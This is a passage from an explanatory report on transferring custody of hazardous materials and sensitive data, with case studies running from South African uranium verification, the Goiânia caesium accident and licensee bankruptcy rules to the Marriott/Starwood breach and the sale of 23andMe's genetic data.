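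Electricity was a useful test because the plant could not enrich uranium without it. A secret production run would probably have used more power than the declared output required. But the electricity data began only in 1980, and the plant had made the uranium for South Africa's first bomb by late 1979. For the years before 1980, the team had to rely on other records, such as registers of material entering and leaving the plant. It also analysed many samples of the enriched and depleted uranium.

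The plant's uranium-235 account did not balance at first. The plant had measured its enriched product carefully but had no formal system for checking measurements of depleted uranium, the material left after enrichment, because its managers thought it had little financial value. There is so much depleted uranium that a small measurement error can make it look as if a large amount of uranium-235 has been stolen. If a plant has 99,000 kg of depleted uranium and records its uranium-235 content as 0.45 per cent when it is really 0.43 per cent, its books will overstate the uranium-235 by 19.8 kg, which is close to the 25 kg that concerns the IAEA.

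The team also decided not to use the plant's yearly figures for unexplained losses. The plant had lacked instruments to measure the uranium inside its equipment, and its managers had been unwilling to stop production to drain the equipment. A new operator that receives figures for past losses should ask how they were measured before adding them up.

In September 1992 the team reported no evidence that South Africa's list was incomplete. On 24 March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk announced that the country had built and dismantled nuclear weapons. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) records that South Africa had completed six devices and part of a seventh. South African officials had melted down the highly enriched uranium and returned it to the civilian nuclear corporation ten days before the safeguards agreement took effect. The 1992 finding about the stock was therefore consistent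 with the disclosure, but it did not reveal the weapons. The team had also visited a military site in the Kalahari and found no evidence of nuclear testing. South Africa had not tested a weapon there, but it had dug two test shafts.

The government destroyed most of the classified weapons documents in the week before the announcement. South African History Online puts the number destroyed at about 12,000 and links the decision to a wish to stop any later government from rebuilding the weapons. But records of the dismantled uranium parts survived, and inspectors could match them with the civilian corporation's accounts. They also compared identification numbers on the remaining components with the logbooks for each weapon and interviewed the main people who had worked on the programme.

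The IAEA recommended destroying the remaining design drawings and, after three months, the archive records. Such documents can help inspectors, but they can also help someone build a weapon. When an operator closes a sensitive programme, it should separate records of how much material existed and where it went from manufacturing instructions, so that it can keep the records and destroy the instructions.

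### How long it took and what remained uncertain

The main work took 22 months, from November 1991 to September 1993. The team carried out 22 inspection missions, inspected individual sites more than 150 times and examined many thousands of records. It revisited the periods when the pilot plant was running or shut down and studied technical reports on chemical losses specific to the plant's process. This greatly reduced the discrepancy. The IAEA then found it "reasonable to conclude" that the declared highly enriched uranium matched what the plant could have produced.

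That is a careful phrase, and several questions were still open:

- The uranium-235 balance at a second, larger enrichment plant, which made low-enriched uranium, still did not agree.
- Nobody had kept records of the natural and depleted uranium sent to the weapons programme. The IAEA saw no sign that substantial amounts were missing.
- South Africa would not name the foreign suppliers of some earlier imports, so the team could not see the shipping papers.

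Cochran's outside estimate, in *High-Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons* (1993), was less reassuring. He calculated that South Africa had 731 kg of roughly 90 per cent enriched uranium, give or take 24 kg, and found an inventory difference equal to two bombs' worth of material. The IAEA's conclusion deserves more weight because its inspectors had the plant records and could take samples. But its 1993 report did not give the remaining discrepancy in kilograms, so readers cannot tell whether it was less than one bomb's worth. An incoming operator should expect to be told the size of any remaining discrepancy.

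### Why repair worked in one country and has stalled in the other

| Condition | South Africa, 1991–1993 | Iran, June 2025–November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier baseline | None for the enrichment plants | A detailed estimate for 13 June 2025, but none for the new Isfahan plant |
| Cooperation | Extensive, though the government hid the weapons programme until March 1993 | No declaration on the bombed sites; only Bushehr open since February 2026 |
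| Records | Many plant records survived from the mid-1970s | Inspectors have not been able to check what survived |
| Physical access | Inspectors entered every place they asked to see | Inspectors have not entered any bombed site |
| Result | Highly enriched uranium consistent with past production; other questions open | No conclusion about the current stock |

Iran has the better starting point in one respect, because inspectors know how much uranium it had in June 2025. If the containers are intact and still carry their markings, inspectors would not have to reconstruct 15 years of production. If explosions opened the containers or Iran moved the material to new ones, the work could take much longer.

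Physical access made the biggest difference. South Africa kept its suppliers' names secret and at first said nothing about its bombs, but the team could still make progress because it could measure the uranium and compare it with the records. Without access, even good records would have been much less useful because no one could have tested them. *Nuclear verification in South Africa* (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995) likewise stresses how much the work depended on entry to closed plants and on the old operating archives.

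South Africa also wanted other countries to believe that it had disarmed, while Iran believes that openness could bring another attack. A commercial seller may have a similar reason to stay silent if it expects the buyer to sue over any shortage it admits. The buyer can offer the seller a short period to correct its records without penalty, provided that the seller reports any suspected theft to the regulator.

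### When intact seals are enough

The operator needs a rule for deciding when to rely on seals instead of measuring everything again. An intact seal is enough if all four of these statements are true:

1. Someone trustworthy measured the contents before attaching the seal.
2. The seal's number matches the old record, and an inspector finds no damage to the seal or any part of the container.
3. A separate record, such as camera pictures or a door log, covers the gap, or the gap was too short for anyone to open the container and close it again without leaving a trace.
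4. Nobody with the skill and equipment to copy the seal controlled the site during the gap.

The team should still count every sealed item and measure a small random sample, in case one of these judgements is wrong. If any statement is false for a container, the team should measure that container and any others the same person could have reached in the same period. For example, if one seal in a locked room has been cut, the team should measure every container in that room, but the cut seal is no reason to measure those in a building across the site with its own guards and cameras.

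The operator should measure everything if the last measurements were unreliable, if containers broke or moved, if a hostile party held the site for weeks, or if one sampled item does not match its declaration. Even if the seals are intact, it should measure everything when a single item could cause a disaster and measuring is safe. If the team has too few instruments to finish quickly, it can put new seals on the remaining containers and list them as unverified until it has measured their contents.

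## When the operator goes bankrupt, disappears or is overthrown

After a company dissolves or a government falls, there may be nobody left to guard a dangerous asset or hand it over. In 1987 four people died in Goiânia, Brazil, because a clinic had moved out of a building and left a radioactive source inside.

### The source left behind in Goiânia

The Instituto Goiano de Radioterapia was a private cancer clinic. According to the IAEA's *The Radiological Accident in Goiania* (1988), Brazil's nuclear regulator, CNEN, let the clinic import a caesium-137 source in 1971 for one of its treatment machines. The licence made a physicist and one of the clinic's doctors jointly responsible for the source. It also required the clinic to report any significant change in its equipment or premises.

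Around the end of 1985 the clinic stopped operating at the site, and a new partnership took over other premises. A second machine, containing cobalt-60, went to the new address. Ownership of the old clinic's contents was in dispute, and the caesium machine stayed where it was. Nobody properly notified CNEN. Most of the building was then demolished, but the treatment rooms were left standing, derelict and open to anyone.

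In September 1987, two men who had heard rumours of valuable equipment removed the part of the machine that held the source and took it home in a wheelbarrow. One of them pierced the capsule with a screwdriver. They sold the pieces to the manager of a junkyard, who noticed that the material inside glowed blue in the dark. Friends and relatives came to see it over several days. Some took home fragments the size of rice grains, and some rubbed the powder on their skin as they would carnival glitter.

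Doctors thought the first patients had eaten bad food or caught a tropical disease, but the junkyard manager's wife suspected the powder. On 28 September she and an employee took the remains of the source by bus to the city's public health department, where she told a doctor that the powder was killing her family. The next morning a visiting physicist borrowed a radiation meter from an office that prospected for uranium. The needle went off the scale while he was still some distance away, so he assumed the meter was broken and went back for another. He returned just in time to stop the fire brigade from throwing the source into a river.

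The manager's wife, his six-year-old niece and two of his employees died, and 28 people suffered radiation burns. The authorities checked about 112,000 people and found 249 contaminated. Workers demolished seven houses and removed 3,500 cubic metres of waste. The source had contained only 93 grams of radioactive material, but this was caesium chloride, a salt that crumbles and dissolves easily. The IAEA also blamed the volume of waste on very strict clean-up limits, which the authorities had chosen under political pressure. According to IRPA's *Goiania's Legacy*, the waste must stay isolated for 300 years. That is ten half-lives of caesium-137, after which about a thousandth of the radioactivity remains.

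### The step that would have stopped it

The clinic was already required to report the move, but nobody checked whether it had. A handover inventory at the end of 1985 would have shown two sources at the old address and only one at the new. Anyone with the old licence could have made that comparison in a few minutes.

CNEN issued the licences, but state health authorities were responsible for inspecting medical sites, and some states inspected more than others. An inspector who visited either address during the next 21 months could have asked about the missing machine. A stronger rule would have barred the clinic from using its new premises until CNEN had confirmed the location of every source on the old licence.

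The ownership dispute should not have left the machine unsecured, because CNEN could have locked it in a neutral store until a court decided who owned it. Without such an arrangement, each side has a reason to leave the disputed object alone, since moving it might look like theft and paying for a guard might look like accepting responsibility for its costs.

The IAEA stressed that nothing can reduce the responsibility of the person liable for a source, but that person can neglect the duty for years if nobody else checks. The agency's other advice, that rules should be specific, simple and enforceable, is more useful here. A duty to send the regulator the serial number and new location of every source before moving any of them leaves much less room for argument than a duty to report "any significant change". The investigators in Goiânia did not know the source's serial number even after the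 accident.

### Telling the regulator about a bankruptcy

A bankruptcy is easier to notice than an abandoned clinic because someone has to file papers in court. Under 10 CFR 30.34(h), a US company licensed to hold radioactive material must notify the NRC in writing immediately after a bankruptcy petition is filed, whether by the company or its creditors, and give the court and filing date. The rule also covers petitions involving an affiliate or a company that controls the licensee, which matters if a parent company pays for the guards.

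Companies in financial trouble do not always send the letter. NRC's *Licensee Bankruptcy and/or Change of Control* (2009) explains that the agency often first learns of the trouble when a licensee stops paying its fees. In other cases, an inspector on a routine visit finds the site abandoned. Trustees and creditors often seize a company's assets without knowing that some of them are radioactive. A regulator should therefore treat an unpaid fee as a reason to telephone the site, and a new trustee should ask for every licence before letting anyone remove equipment.

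Beardsley and colleagues explain that a company that files for bankruptcy must still secure its material and any contaminated buildings, protect sensitive information and computer networks, keep enough trained staff, and transfer material only to companies licensed to receive it. The licence stays in force, even after its printed expiry date, until the NRC ends it in writing.

### Liquidation and reorganisation

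US bankruptcy law offers companies two main routes. In a Chapter 7 liquidation, a trustee sells what the company owns and distributes the money. In a Chapter 11 reorganisation, the company keeps trading while it negotiates a plan to repay part of its debts.

| Question | Liquidation | Reorganisation |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the site? | A trustee, who may never have seen radioactive material | Usually the existing managers, under court supervision |
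| What happens to the staff? | Most leave, sometimes within days | Many stay while the company can pay them |
| Where does the material go? | To another licensee or to disposal | It usually stays |
| What must the NRC approve? | Any transfer of the licence, or its termination | The reorganised company, before it takes control |
| What is most likely to go wrong? | Nobody left on site understands the material | Managers save money on guards and safety tests |

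A reorganisation can turn into a liquidation if the company or its creditors have the case converted. The best time to prepare for this is while the company still employs its radiation safety officer. Even if its managers expect the business to recover, the company can update its inventory of radioactive sources, get a price for removing each one and find a licensee willing to take it.

Like a buyer, a company that emerges from Chapter 11 needs the NRC's written consent before it takes control of licensed work. Its creditors have often exchanged what they were owed for shares and can now choose its directors. Anyone who acquires contaminated property from the licensee before the clean-up is finished must obtain a licence and complete the clean-up.

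### What creditors and trustees may not do

A bankruptcy petition triggers an automatic stay, which stops most lawsuits and debt collection against the company so that the fastest creditor can't take everything. Governments can still enforce health, safety and environmental law under an exception to the stay, so a regulator can order the company to repair a fence or guard a radioactive source. The regulator can't use the exception to collect an old fine ahead of the other creditors.

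Once a bankruptcy case begins, managers or the trustee can generally spend the company's assets only under court supervision and in the order of priority the law sets. An unpaid guard firm may leave before a judge hears about the problem. Whoever runs the site should therefore ask the court in the first few days for permission to pay for guards, alarms, electricity and safety staff, and attach a list of the material those payments protect.

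Trustees can normally abandon property that costs more to keep than it would fetch. The US Supreme Court limited that power in *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986). Quanta Resources, a bankrupt waste-oil processor, had stored more than 70,000 gallons of oil contaminated with PCBs (toxic industrial chemicals) in leaking containers at a site in New York. The trustee could not sell the site and abandoned it, ending the 24-hour guard service and shutting down the fire-suppression system. New York then cleaned up most of the site for about $2.5 million.

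The court ruled by five votes to four that a trustee may not abandon property in breach of a law reasonably designed to protect public health or safety from identified hazards. The dissenting justices found no such limit in the bankruptcy code. The majority kept its exception narrow by excluding speculative dangers and violations that might happen later.

This rule would easily cover a caesium source in an unlocked building, if someone had identified it. The ruling does not help with a source missing from the trustee's list, and it provides no money if the bankrupt estate has none. It concerns abandonment, which is a separate question from the automatic stay, although Beardsley and colleagues cite the ruling when discussing exceptions to the stay.

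### Setting money aside before the bankruptcy

The NRC requires some licensees to show in advance that money will be available for decommissioning. This is called financial assurance, and it may be a trust fund, a bond, or a bank's promise to pay if the company cannot.

Suppose a company has $2 million in assets and $20 million in debts, including $1 million to clean up its site. If the regulator ranks equally with the other creditors, it gets ten cents on the dollar, or $100,000. If a bank has already promised $1 million for the clean-up, the regulator can claim the full amount from the bank. A guarantee from the company's parent is cheaper but weaker, because the same crisis may bankrupt both companies.

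The financial assurance requirement leaves out many dangerous sources. Under the long-standing threshold in 10 CFR 30.35, a licensee needs financial assurance for sealed caesium-137 only if it holds more than 100,000 curies (a unit of radioactivity). The source in Goiânia contained 1,375 curies. A similar clinic in the United States could therefore have closed without setting aside any money to remove its machine. A threshold based on the amount of radioactivity makes sense for large irradiation plants, but a single source left in an unlocked room can lead to far greater expense than removing it would have.

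### The explosives at Al Qaqaa

When a government falls, there may be no court to appoint a trustee and no regulator to receive a notice. The army that takes the territory then becomes the new operator, whether or not it planned for that role.

Al Qaqaa was a military-industrial complex about 50 km south of Baghdad. It stored HMX, a powerful explosive that can be used to detonate a nuclear weapon. The IAEA had sealed the HMX but allowed Iraq to keep it for civilian uses such as quarrying. Inspectors checked the stock in January 2003 and found the seals intact in mid-March, a few days before the US-led invasion.

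In October 2004 Iraq's interim government told the IAEA that looters had taken about 342 tonnes of explosives after 9 April 2003, the day Baghdad fell. The missing material was about 195 tonnes of HMX, 141 tonnes of RDX and 6 tonnes of PETN. The news became public just over a week before the US presidential election, and much of the argument was about when the explosives had disappeared.

Pentagon officials suggested that Iraqi forces might have moved the missing explosives before US troops arrived in early April. They released a satellite picture from 17 March that showed trucks outside one of the bunkers. A US officer also said his unit had removed about 250 tons of munitions from the complex on 13 April, though he could not say whether these included any of the missing explosives.

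However, a television crew from Minnesota had filmed US soldiers opening bunkers at the site on 18 April. The film showed drums of explosives and what looked like an IAEA seal. US search teams found no sealed material when they visited in May.

The film is better evidence than a satellite picture of trucks, and strong evidence that some of the HMX was still there nine days after Baghdad fell, but it doesn't show that all of it was. It also has little bearing on the RDX, most of which the IAEA said was at a separate store, Al Mahaweel. Looters or an organised group could have removed all 342 tonnes from an unguarded site in a few weeks, since this would have taken about 34 trips by a ten-tonne lorry.

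The seals could not stop anyone from taking the explosives, but they showed which bunkers held them. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's director general, had described the HMX to the UN Security Council in January 2003, so the invading governments knew that it existed. An army that expects to take over such a site should assign guards to each sealed store before it arrives. Its soldiers should also photograph every seal before they cut it and record what they destroy. Nobody kept such a record at Al Qaqaa, so investigators could not rule out that US troops had destroyed some of the explosives.

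### Removing uranium from Kazakhstan

The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 left about 580 kg of highly enriched uranium at the Ulba plant in eastern Kazakhstan. It was about 90 per cent uranium-235, so it contained roughly 20 times the 25 kg of uranium-235 that the IAEA considers might be enough for a bomb. The Soviet authorities had intended the material for submarine fuel. Kazakhstan had no use for it and little money to protect it.

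Kazakh officials told the US embassy about the uranium in 1993. An American specialist took samples early the next year, so both governments knew what the material was before they agreed on terms. In October 1994 a US team of 31 people arrived at the plant in an operation called Project Sapphire. They spent about a month measuring the material and repacking it into 448 shipping containers. Three US military transport aircraft then flew it to the United States, and the two governments announced the operation after the uranium arrived. Kazakhstan received cash and aid worth roughly $25 million to $30 million.

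That is between $1.2 million and $1.5 million for each 25 kg of uranium-235, not counting the team and the flights. Guarding the uranium in Kazakhstan would have been cheaper at first, but someone would have had to pay for it every year, and the protection would have depended on every later government.

Kazakhstan had advantages that Iraq lacked. The plant's staff had stayed and knew where the uranium was, the country's new government wanted to get rid of it, nobody was fighting nearby, and the whole stock fitted into three aircraft. Even so, more than a year passed between the first conversation and the flights, so the plant needed guards while the governments negotiated.

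### Syria's undeclared chemical weapons

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the treaty, verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities Syria had declared. But its inspectors kept finding gaps in the declaration. They had raised 26 issues with President Bashar al-Assad's government and resolved only seven by the time rebels overthrew him in December 2024.

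The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) makes clear that Syria's treaty obligations remain in force whoever governs it. The new authorities therefore inherited a legal duty to declare weapons that the old government had hidden, though they may not have known where those weapons were. In addition to 26 declared locations, the OPCW had information about more than 100 others that might have been involved in the programme. Its teams visited more than 20 locations between March 2025 and May 2026. At that rate, visiting the rest would take about another six years.

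In January 2026, inspectors visiting the Aleppo area learned that 75 undeclared cylinders had vanished from a location previously reported to the OPCW. The Syrian army opened an investigation. The OPCW has not said what the cylinders contained, so their disappearance does not prove that anyone stole a chemical weapon. Still, reporting a location is not enough to protect its contents, and the authorities need to post a guard or move the contents to a secure store on the day someone finds them.

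Fighting can also interrupt the work. OPCW staff left Syria on 17 March 2026 because of threats in the region and resumed deployments only after conditions improved. In May they searched several undeclared sites and found dozens of chemical munitions, ingredients for the nerve agent sarin, and equipment for mixing and storing chemical weapons. Syria's representative to the OPCW put the munitions total at more than 70 rockets and aerial bombs, according to The National's *Syria finds remnants of Assad's chemical weapons* (2026).

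Syria then corrected its declaration. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council in September that Syria had added a production facility, two storage facilities, empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents. In August OPCW inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs. Al-Monitor's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026) reports that the bombs belonged to the category for unfilled munitions and other equipment. Destroying them stops anyone from filling them later but does not reduce the amount of poison in the country.

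The new government has cooperated much more than the old one. By October it had given the OPCW more than 100,000 documents, according to its foreign minister, quoted in Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. It has let inspectors interview former weapons experts and visit places that Assad's government had kept closed. The OPCW's members restored Syria's suspended rights on 9 July. The new leaders can blame every discovery on their predecessors, so honesty is easier for them than for an operator admitting its own violations.

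The new declaration is still incomplete despite Syria's cooperation. Assad's government hid or destroyed many records, some sites are damaged or mined, and the people who know most may face prosecution. Syria has 18 suspects in custody over chemical attacks. Witnesses may tell interviewers more about hidden stocks if prosecutors agree in advance how they will use information witnesses give about locations. In November, the Syrian state news agency SANA reported that inspectors had found more equipment at the start of that month, probably for producing or using chemical weapons.

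Destroying old munitions also destroys evidence of who made and used them. The OPCW and Syria have been working on a faster way to destroy weapons where they are found. The procedure must protect staff and the environment and preserve evidence of past attacks. A team should photograph each munition, record its markings and take samples before destroying it. If a munition is too unstable for that, the team should at least record its position and explain why it could not do more.

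### What each remedy costs

Operators and governments can prepare for these failures by setting money aside, maintaining an organisation that can take over abandoned assets (a custodian of last resort), or removing dangerous material early.

| Remedy | Main cost | Who usually pays | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funds set aside | Bank fees or money the operator cannot use | The operator | The sum is too small, or the guarantor fails too |
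| Custodian of last resort | Permanent staff, vehicles and storage | Governments | They stop paying, or nobody reports the asset |
| Early removal | Packing, transport, disposal and sometimes compensation | The owner or a foreign government | The owner refuses or hides part of the stock |

Setting funds aside is usually the fairest choice for a company, because whoever profits from the material pays to make it safe. If a bank charges 2 per cent a year to guarantee $1 million, the company pays $20,000 a year. This is modest for a large plant but might persuade a small clinic to use a different treatment machine. The money also has to come with instructions for spending it, for example on guards.

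A custodian of last resort can take custody when nobody else will. The US Department of Energy runs a programme that has collected tens of thousands of unwanted radioactive sources. A free service can encourage operators to leave their material for the government, so the custodian should be able to recover its costs from any owner who can still pay.

The OPCW does some of this work in Syria, where the government has custody of the weapons but lacks much of the equipment and training it needs. The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026) reports that the organisation was short of a quarter of its $91 million annual budget in November 2026, mainly because of unpaid US contributions. It had used up a reserve of €8 million and planned to pause operations in December, including deployments to Syria. A custodian needs enough money in reserve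 to finish urgent work when its largest contributor does not pay. The OPCW's €8 million covers only about five weeks of its budget, though a reserve of a full year's budget would probably be too much to ask of its members.

Early removal gives the most lasting protection because it leaves nothing at the site to guard. It can be expensive, and it works only for material that someone has declared or found, as became clear in Syria after 2014. Contaminated soil and buildings are often impractical to remove, so sites that have them need funds set aside.

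A refundable deposit would combine two of these remedies for radioactive sources in hospitals and factories. The buyer would pay the cost of returning the source at purchase, and would get the money back, minus transport, once the supplier confirmed that the source had arrived. A clinic moving out would then have a financial reason to deal with an old machine, and if the clinic disappeared, the regulator could use the deposit to collect the machine. Governments rarely pay deposits on their own weapons. For those weapons, other countries have to offer removal while the people in charge are willing to accept it, and pay for guards until the last shipment leaves.

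## Handing over sensitive data and signing keys

A company that hands over its customer database may still have copies on a backup drive, a developer's laptop or a supplier's server, and a joint inventory covers only the copies someone listed. The incoming operator therefore also has to find out who had access and what they copied, replace the passwords and access keys, and get evidence that the outgoing operator has deleted the copies it should no longer have.

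### Looking for copies that nobody listed

The team starts with the outgoing operator's list of systems, then checks storage bills, backup schedules, supplier contracts and records of large exports for signs of copies that aren't on it. For each copy, the team records the hash, the location, who can open it and whether the buyer will keep it.

Two independent searches can give a rough idea of how many copies both have missed. Suppose the first search finds 40 copies and the second finds 30, of which 24 are on both lists. The second search found 24 of the first search's 40, or 60 per cent. If it also found 60 per cent of all the copies, there are 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50 in total. The two lists contain 46 different copies, so about four are on neither list.

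The estimate assumes that every copy is equally easy to find. Some are harder to find, so the true number is probably higher. The estimate also does not cover copies outside the company's systems.

Access logs are the main evidence about those outside copies, but they help only if the system recorded the right events and someone kept the records. A company that deletes its logs after 90 days can't trace an intrusion that began two years ago. The outgoing operator should stop deleting logs as soon as sale talks become serious. It should also give the buyer a hashed copy before the sale closes.

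### The intruder in Starwood's network

When Marriott bought Starwood, a rival hotel company, it inherited a network that had already been compromised. According to *In the Matter of Marriott International, Inc*, a 2024 complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission, an intruder broke into a Starwood web server in late July 2014, installed malware and collected administrators' passwords, which gave them access to much of the internal network.

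When Marriott completed its purchase of Starwood on 23 September 2016, an intruder had been in Starwood's network for almost 26 months. Marriott had announced the $12.2 billion deal on 16 November 2015. Four days later, Starwood told customers about a separate breach, which had lasted 14 months and exposed the payment card details of more than 40,000 people. Marriott reviewed Starwood's security during the ten months before closing, including the failures behind that breach, but did not find the intruder who was still in the network.

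Marriott continued to use Starwood's network but kept it separate from its own. On 7 September 2018 the intruder set off an alert by running a command on a database table that contained payment card details. Accenture, the contractor that managed the database, told Marriott the next day, but the intruder still exported more guest data on 10 September. Marriott did not confirm that the incident had compromised personal data until 19 November, when it decrypted two deleted files.

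The breach affected 339 million guest records, including more than 5.25 million unencrypted passport numbers. Some guests had more than one record, so the number of people affected is probably lower. The intruder had put malware on more than 480 systems at 58 locations. The FTC alleged that poor logging had prevented the companies from working out what data had left their networks.

Much of the damage may have occurred before the sale. Simmons & Simmons' *Marriott penalty notice* (2020) records that the intruder copied parts of the database into files between April 2015 and May 2016. If those files left the network, even a perfect search on the first day after closing could not have prevented that loss, though it could have ended the intruder's access two years earlier.

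### Which checks could have found the intruder

The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, identified several weaknesses Marriott could have corrected after it took over. Stephenson Harwood's *An analysis of the Monetary Penalty Notice* (2020) describes them in detail. The table lists them, along with two searches Marriott could have made.

| Check | When it was possible | What it might have found |
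|---|---|---|
| Ask which machines the investigators of the first breach had examined, and search the others | Before closing, if Starwood agreed | The malware on the web server |
| Install forensic tools on every Starwood device | From the day of closing | Remote-access tools and password-stealing software |
| Log what administrators do inside the payment card network | From the day of closing | An outsider using an administrator's account |
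| Record the creation of files on database servers | From the day of closing | Any new bulk copy of guest records |
| Set alerts on every table of personal data | From the day of closing | Access to guest records that contained no card details |

The last check might have made the biggest difference, because Marriott had set alerts only on tables that held card details. The intruder could read names, addresses and passport numbers in other tables without triggering an alert. The ICO accepted that card data needed extra protection, but not that this justified having no alerts on the rest. It also thought logging new files would have been practical, since staff rarely exported whole databases and there would have been few false alarms.

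There is good evidence that forensic tools would have worked. After the alert, Marriott installed them on about 70,000 Starwood devices, and its investigators found the malware within weeks, according to Orrick's *Marriott Secures 80% Reduction in ICO Fine, but Here's What You Missed…* (2020). An earlier search would have been harder because investigators would have had no alert to work from.

The buyer should first copy the logs, then find and remove the malware, and only then change the passwords, using machines it knows to be clean. If it changes the passwords while malware is still collecting them, the intruder gets the new ones too. It can close former employees' accounts immediately, which the FTC said Marriott and Starwood had often been slow to do.

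### How far a buyer can investigate before closing

In 2019 the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) provisionally found that Marriott had not investigated Starwood thoroughly enough when buying it, as ITPro's *Marriott fined £99m for 2018 data breach* reported. The ICO proposed a fine of £99.2 million. Its final decision in October 2020 dropped that finding and set the fine at £18.4 million. According to Clifford Chance's *UK Information Commissioner Imposes Second Significantly Reduced GDPR Penalty* (2020), the ICO acknowledged that a buyer may be unable to investigate a competitor in depth during a takeover.

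Orrick gives several reasons for this. English law places no general duty on a seller to disclose problems. In the takeover of a UK public company, rival bidders can demand whatever information the first bidder receives, so the target has a reason to share little. A seller may also have promised confidentiality to its customers or suppliers.

Marriott told the ICO that it could do only a limited investigation, while the FTC described a ten-month review. Both accounts could be right, since a buyer can spend months reading reports about a network without searching any of its machines.

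The ICO fined Marriott only for its conduct between 25 May 2018, when the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect, and 17 September 2018. It held that the duty to investigate is "not time-limited" and continues after a purchase. Marriott improved Starwood's systems after closing the purchase, but the ICO said those improvements missed easily detectable deficiencies. Marriott had planned to retire the old network early in 2018, then postponed the retirement to the end of the year. The ICO did not accept this plan as an excuse for weak security in the meantime. It also held that hiring Accenture did not reduce Marriott's responsibility.

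The ICO decided that Marriott had not broken the law by believing two independent assessors who wrongly reported that everyone entering the payment card network needed a second proof of identity besides a password. One report came before the purchase and the other after it.

This is a fair division of responsibility. The buyer often can't search the seller's machines before closing, but it can search them on the first day afterwards. To be ready, it can hire the investigators and agree on the tools before closing. If the data are very sensitive, the buyer can also make closing conditional on a search by an outside firm that reports only whether it found an intruder, which reveals few of the seller's commercial secrets to a competitor.

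In the United States, Marriott agreed to pay $52 million to 49 states and the District of Columbia. The FTC had no power to impose a civil penalty, according to The Record's *Marriott required to pay $52 million, beef up information security*. The FTC's settlement requires Marriott to get an outside security assessment every two years and give American customers a way to request deletion of their data. The UK fine and the state settlement together came to about 0.6 per cent of the announced purchase price.

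Moving the data to the buyer's network isn't always safer. The FTC alleged that other intruders were in Marriott's own network from September to December 2018 and again in early 2020, and reached more than 5.2 million guest records. *Marriott's Settlement with the FTC*, from NYU, advises buyers not to connect an acquired company's systems to their own until they can do so securely.

### The sale of 23andMe's genetic data

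Marriott's customers lost control of their data through a break-in. When 23andMe, which sold DNA tests to consumers, went bankrupt in March 2025, the question was whether a court could lawfully sell its customers' data. *The precarious future of consumer genetic privacy* (Ram, Prince and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of people affected at more than 15 million.

23andMe first wanted to appoint its own customer data representative, but at the end of April it agreed to an independent privacy ombudsman. *The 23andMe Bankruptcy* (Guerrini and McGuire, 2025) explains that the ombudsman's task included examining the buyer's security programme and the sale's costs and benefits for customers. The court appointed Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis.

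Richards, the privacy ombudsman in 23andMe's bankruptcy, filed a 211-page report on 11 June 2025. He could not "conclude with certainty" that the sale was consistent with the company's privacy policy and public statements, according to Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Privacy Ombudsman Urges User Consent Pre-Data Sale* (2025). He recommended asking customers for separate consent before selling their data, and thought any buyer should at least honour the existing privacy policies. WashU's *Richards serves as privacy ombudsman in 23andMe bankruptcy case* (2025) reports that attorneys general in 27 states had claimed the sale could violate state privacy laws.

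TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit set up by 23andMe's co-founder and former chief executive, Anne Wojcicki, outbid the drug company Regeneron with a $305 million offer. That is about $20 per person in the database, although the price also included a telehealth business. A judge approved the sale on 27 June, and it closed on 14 July without the separate consent that Richards had recommended.

TTAM promised to keep the existing privacy policies and set up a consumer privacy advisory board. It also agreed not to transfer the genetic data unless the next owner accepted equivalent protections. The last commitment matters most because it covers the next change of control, but it could be hard to enforce if TTAM itself ran out of money.

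California's attorney general objected that the state's genetic privacy law requires customers to opt in before a company sells their data to a third party. Public Citizen, a consumer group, made a similar argument. Ram and colleagues accept that customers may be relieved that the data went to familiar leadership, but warn that the next buyer may be someone else. The familiar leadership also offers limited reassurance about security, because Wojcicki was chief executive in 2023, when intruders used passwords stolen from other websites to obtain information about 6.9 million 23andMe customers.

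Asking customers for consent is the right approach, but some may never reply. If their data stays with the bankrupt company, there may soon be nobody left there to protect it. The court should set a deadline, require the company to delete the data of anyone who has not agreed by then, and reserve enough money to pay security staff until the deletion is complete. This would reduce the sale price and leave less for creditors.

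### What customers could delete

23andMe customers could close their accounts, ask the company to discard their saliva samples and withdraw from future research. The company's interim chief executive told Congress in June 2025 that about 1.9 million customers had asked it to delete their data since the bankruptcy.

The company could not remove a customer's data from completed research. Its privacy policy also allowed it and its laboratory to keep genetic information, dates of birth and sex where the law required them to keep test records. Customers could delete only their own data, and a relative's test still reveals a good deal about someone who has closed an account, because a parent and child share half their DNA.

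Customers also had to take the company's word for the deletion. A business that receives a deletion certificate from a seller is in much the same position, though it can demand better evidence.

### The limits of proof of deletion

Deleting a file usually removes only the computer's record of where the file is. The contents stay on the drive until something overwrites them, which is why investigators can often recover deleted files, as Marriott's investigators did. To erase the data itself, an operator can overwrite the whole drive, destroy it, or, if the data were encrypted from the start, destroy every copy of the encryption key. Destroying the key is quick and also works for backups, but it fails if someone kept a copy of the key or an unencrypted copy of the data.

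Each method can show that someone wiped a particular drive or destroyed a particular key. None can show that no other copy exists, because no test of one drive reveals what is on another. The incoming operator should therefore ask for evidence about each listed copy:

- the serial number of the drive or the name of the storage account
- the hash of what was on it
- the deletion method and date, and the name of a witness
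- the date on which any remaining backup will expire
- a signed statement from every supplier that received the data

The contract should also let the buyer inspect the seller's systems for about a year and make the seller pay if a copy turns up. These terms give the seller a reason to search thoroughly for remaining copies, though they don't prove deletion.

Deletion can also come too early. If the seller wipes its servers on the day of the sale, it may destroy the only evidence of an intruder. The parties should first make a sealed copy of the logs and any suspicious files, and give it to someone who will not use the data for business.

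### The keys that browsers rely on

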